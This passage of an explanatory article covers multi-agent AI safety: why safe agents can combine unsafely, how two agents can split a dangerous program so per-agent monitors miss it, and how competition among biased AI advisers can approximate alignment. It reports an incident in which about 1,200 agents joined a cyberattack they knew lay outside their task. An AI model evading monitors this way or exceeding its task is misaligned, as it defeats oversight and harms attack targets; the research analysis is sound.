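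Spera says the mathematics is not new and security researchers have studied similar problems for decades. In practice, checking agents one at a time is not enough. If developers know all the rules, they can pool the capabilities of the agents that will work together and compute everything the pool can reach. This takes time roughly proportional to the total length of the rules, so finding the rules is probably harder. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% involved a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such dependencies therefore seem common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they make something dangerous possible.

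*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives an example with senders and listeners. Each sender sends its own number to its partner and stops. Each listener runs a dangerous program if it receives its own number, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because senders never run anything and a listener without a partner never receives a number.

A regulator cannot make a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with listener 2, and sender 2 is safe with listener 1, so all four must be on the list. But then sender 1 and listener 1 are both on the list, and that pair runs the dangerous program.

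A list that contains only senders is safe but not exact, because it excludes many harmless pairs. The regulator could instead approve pairs of agents, but 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, and larger groups could still fail in ways that pairs don't.

Franco and Gershenson also show how two agents can split up a dangerous program. One agent encodes the input, and the other decodes it and does the rest of the computation. Neither part is equivalent to the whole program, so even a perfect detector would let both through if it checked only one agent at a time. A monitor with access to both agents' records could reconstruct the program, but the agents may belong to different companies.

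Some evidence suggests that similar problems occur in practice. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which combinations of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models in isolation. They also describe a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 90% of the agents active there took part in a cyberattack, even though they recognized that it was outside their task. The messages probably spread the behavior, but to be sure we would have to know what each agent would have done alone.

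Neither theorem is about averaging behavior. If a coin toss chooses between the agent that reads files and the agent that sends email, and only the chosen agent runs, nothing leaks. Running both agents together is unsafe, because one can email what the other reads. Proving that an acceptable set is convex therefore doesn't show what its members can do together.

### When only the average matters

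Gaps in an acceptable set matter much less when a standard applies only to the average of a large population. Suppose an AI system controls 1,000 water heaters, each of which must be either off or running at 2 kilowatts. No single heater can run at 0.74 kilowatts, but the fleet averages that when 370 heaters are on. The fleet's possible averages are 0.002 kilowatts apart, a thousandth of the 2-kilowatt gap for a single heater.

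The Shapley–Folkman theorem extends this to several quantities at once. Suppose there are N systems, each with its own set of acceptable options, and we measure d quantities, such as power use and noise. Suppose also that each system could use any weighted average of its own options. The theorem implies that the fleet can reach any average this allows with at most d systems using these in-between options and the rest using their original ones.

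Replacing those d options with real ones changes the fleet's average by at most d/N times the largest distance between two options of one system. With two quantities (d = 2) and 1,000 systems (N = 1,000), the change is at most 0.2% of that distance. The set of possible averages is therefore nearly convex, even if no single system's set is.

This result doesn't help the zookeeper who didn't want half a lion and half an eagle, but a country with 100 zoos can average half of each animal per zoo by buying 50 lions and 50 eagles. If half of all cars keep left and half keep right, their average position is the middle of the road, but the theorem doesn't make this safe because crashes depend on which cars meet.

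### Misaligned advisers in competition

A group can also serve people better than any of its members would alone. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults medical AI models from several drug companies. Each company wants the patient to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose three companies each sell one drug, and each values its own drug 0.3 more than the doctor does. Averaging the companies' values gives every drug the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor does.

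More generally, Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility function for every action and every state of the world. Apart from the constant, the user's utility function is therefore close to the convex hull of the providers' utility functions. In one version of their model, each provider commits to a policy for its AI, and the user evaluates all the AIs and uses only the best one. In every Nash equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI.

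To see why, suppose the user were more than 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI. Any provider could then win the user by offering the aligned AI's policy. In equilibrium, no provider would gain from doing this, so each provider's utility must be at least as high under the current outcome as under the aligned one. The same must then be true of the weighted average of their utilities. But this average matches the user's utility to within ε, so it must be lower under the current outcome, which is a contradiction.

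Nobody has to know the weights for this to work, but the result depends on several other assumptions:

- The providers reach an equilibrium, although finding one is computationally hard even in simpler games.
- They commit to fixed policies, and any of them could offer the aligned one.
- Their AIs all have the same information.
- They care about what the user does, even if the user chooses a competitor's AI.
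- The user can predict how useful each AI will be and then use the chosen one as well as possible.

In another version, where the user consults all the AIs, the guarantee also requires that a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action.

The convex hull assumption fails if the providers share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The companies' average still gives each drug a bonus of 0.1 but gives no bonus to prescribing nothing, and adding a constant can't remove the difference. The smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the guarantee only limits the doctor's loss to 0.1. Competition between the companies can stop them from favoring their own drugs but may not stop them from encouraging overprescription.

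Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages can come close to a user's values. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt that told a language model how to judge moral scenarios, then tried to match the judgments it gave under the original prompt. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single variation. In a similar test with people's average movie ratings, the reduction was about 71%. Weighting all the variations equally worked poorly, and for movies it was worse than the best single variation.

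These tests support the convex hull assumption for those tasks, but they don't involve competition. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a significant gain.
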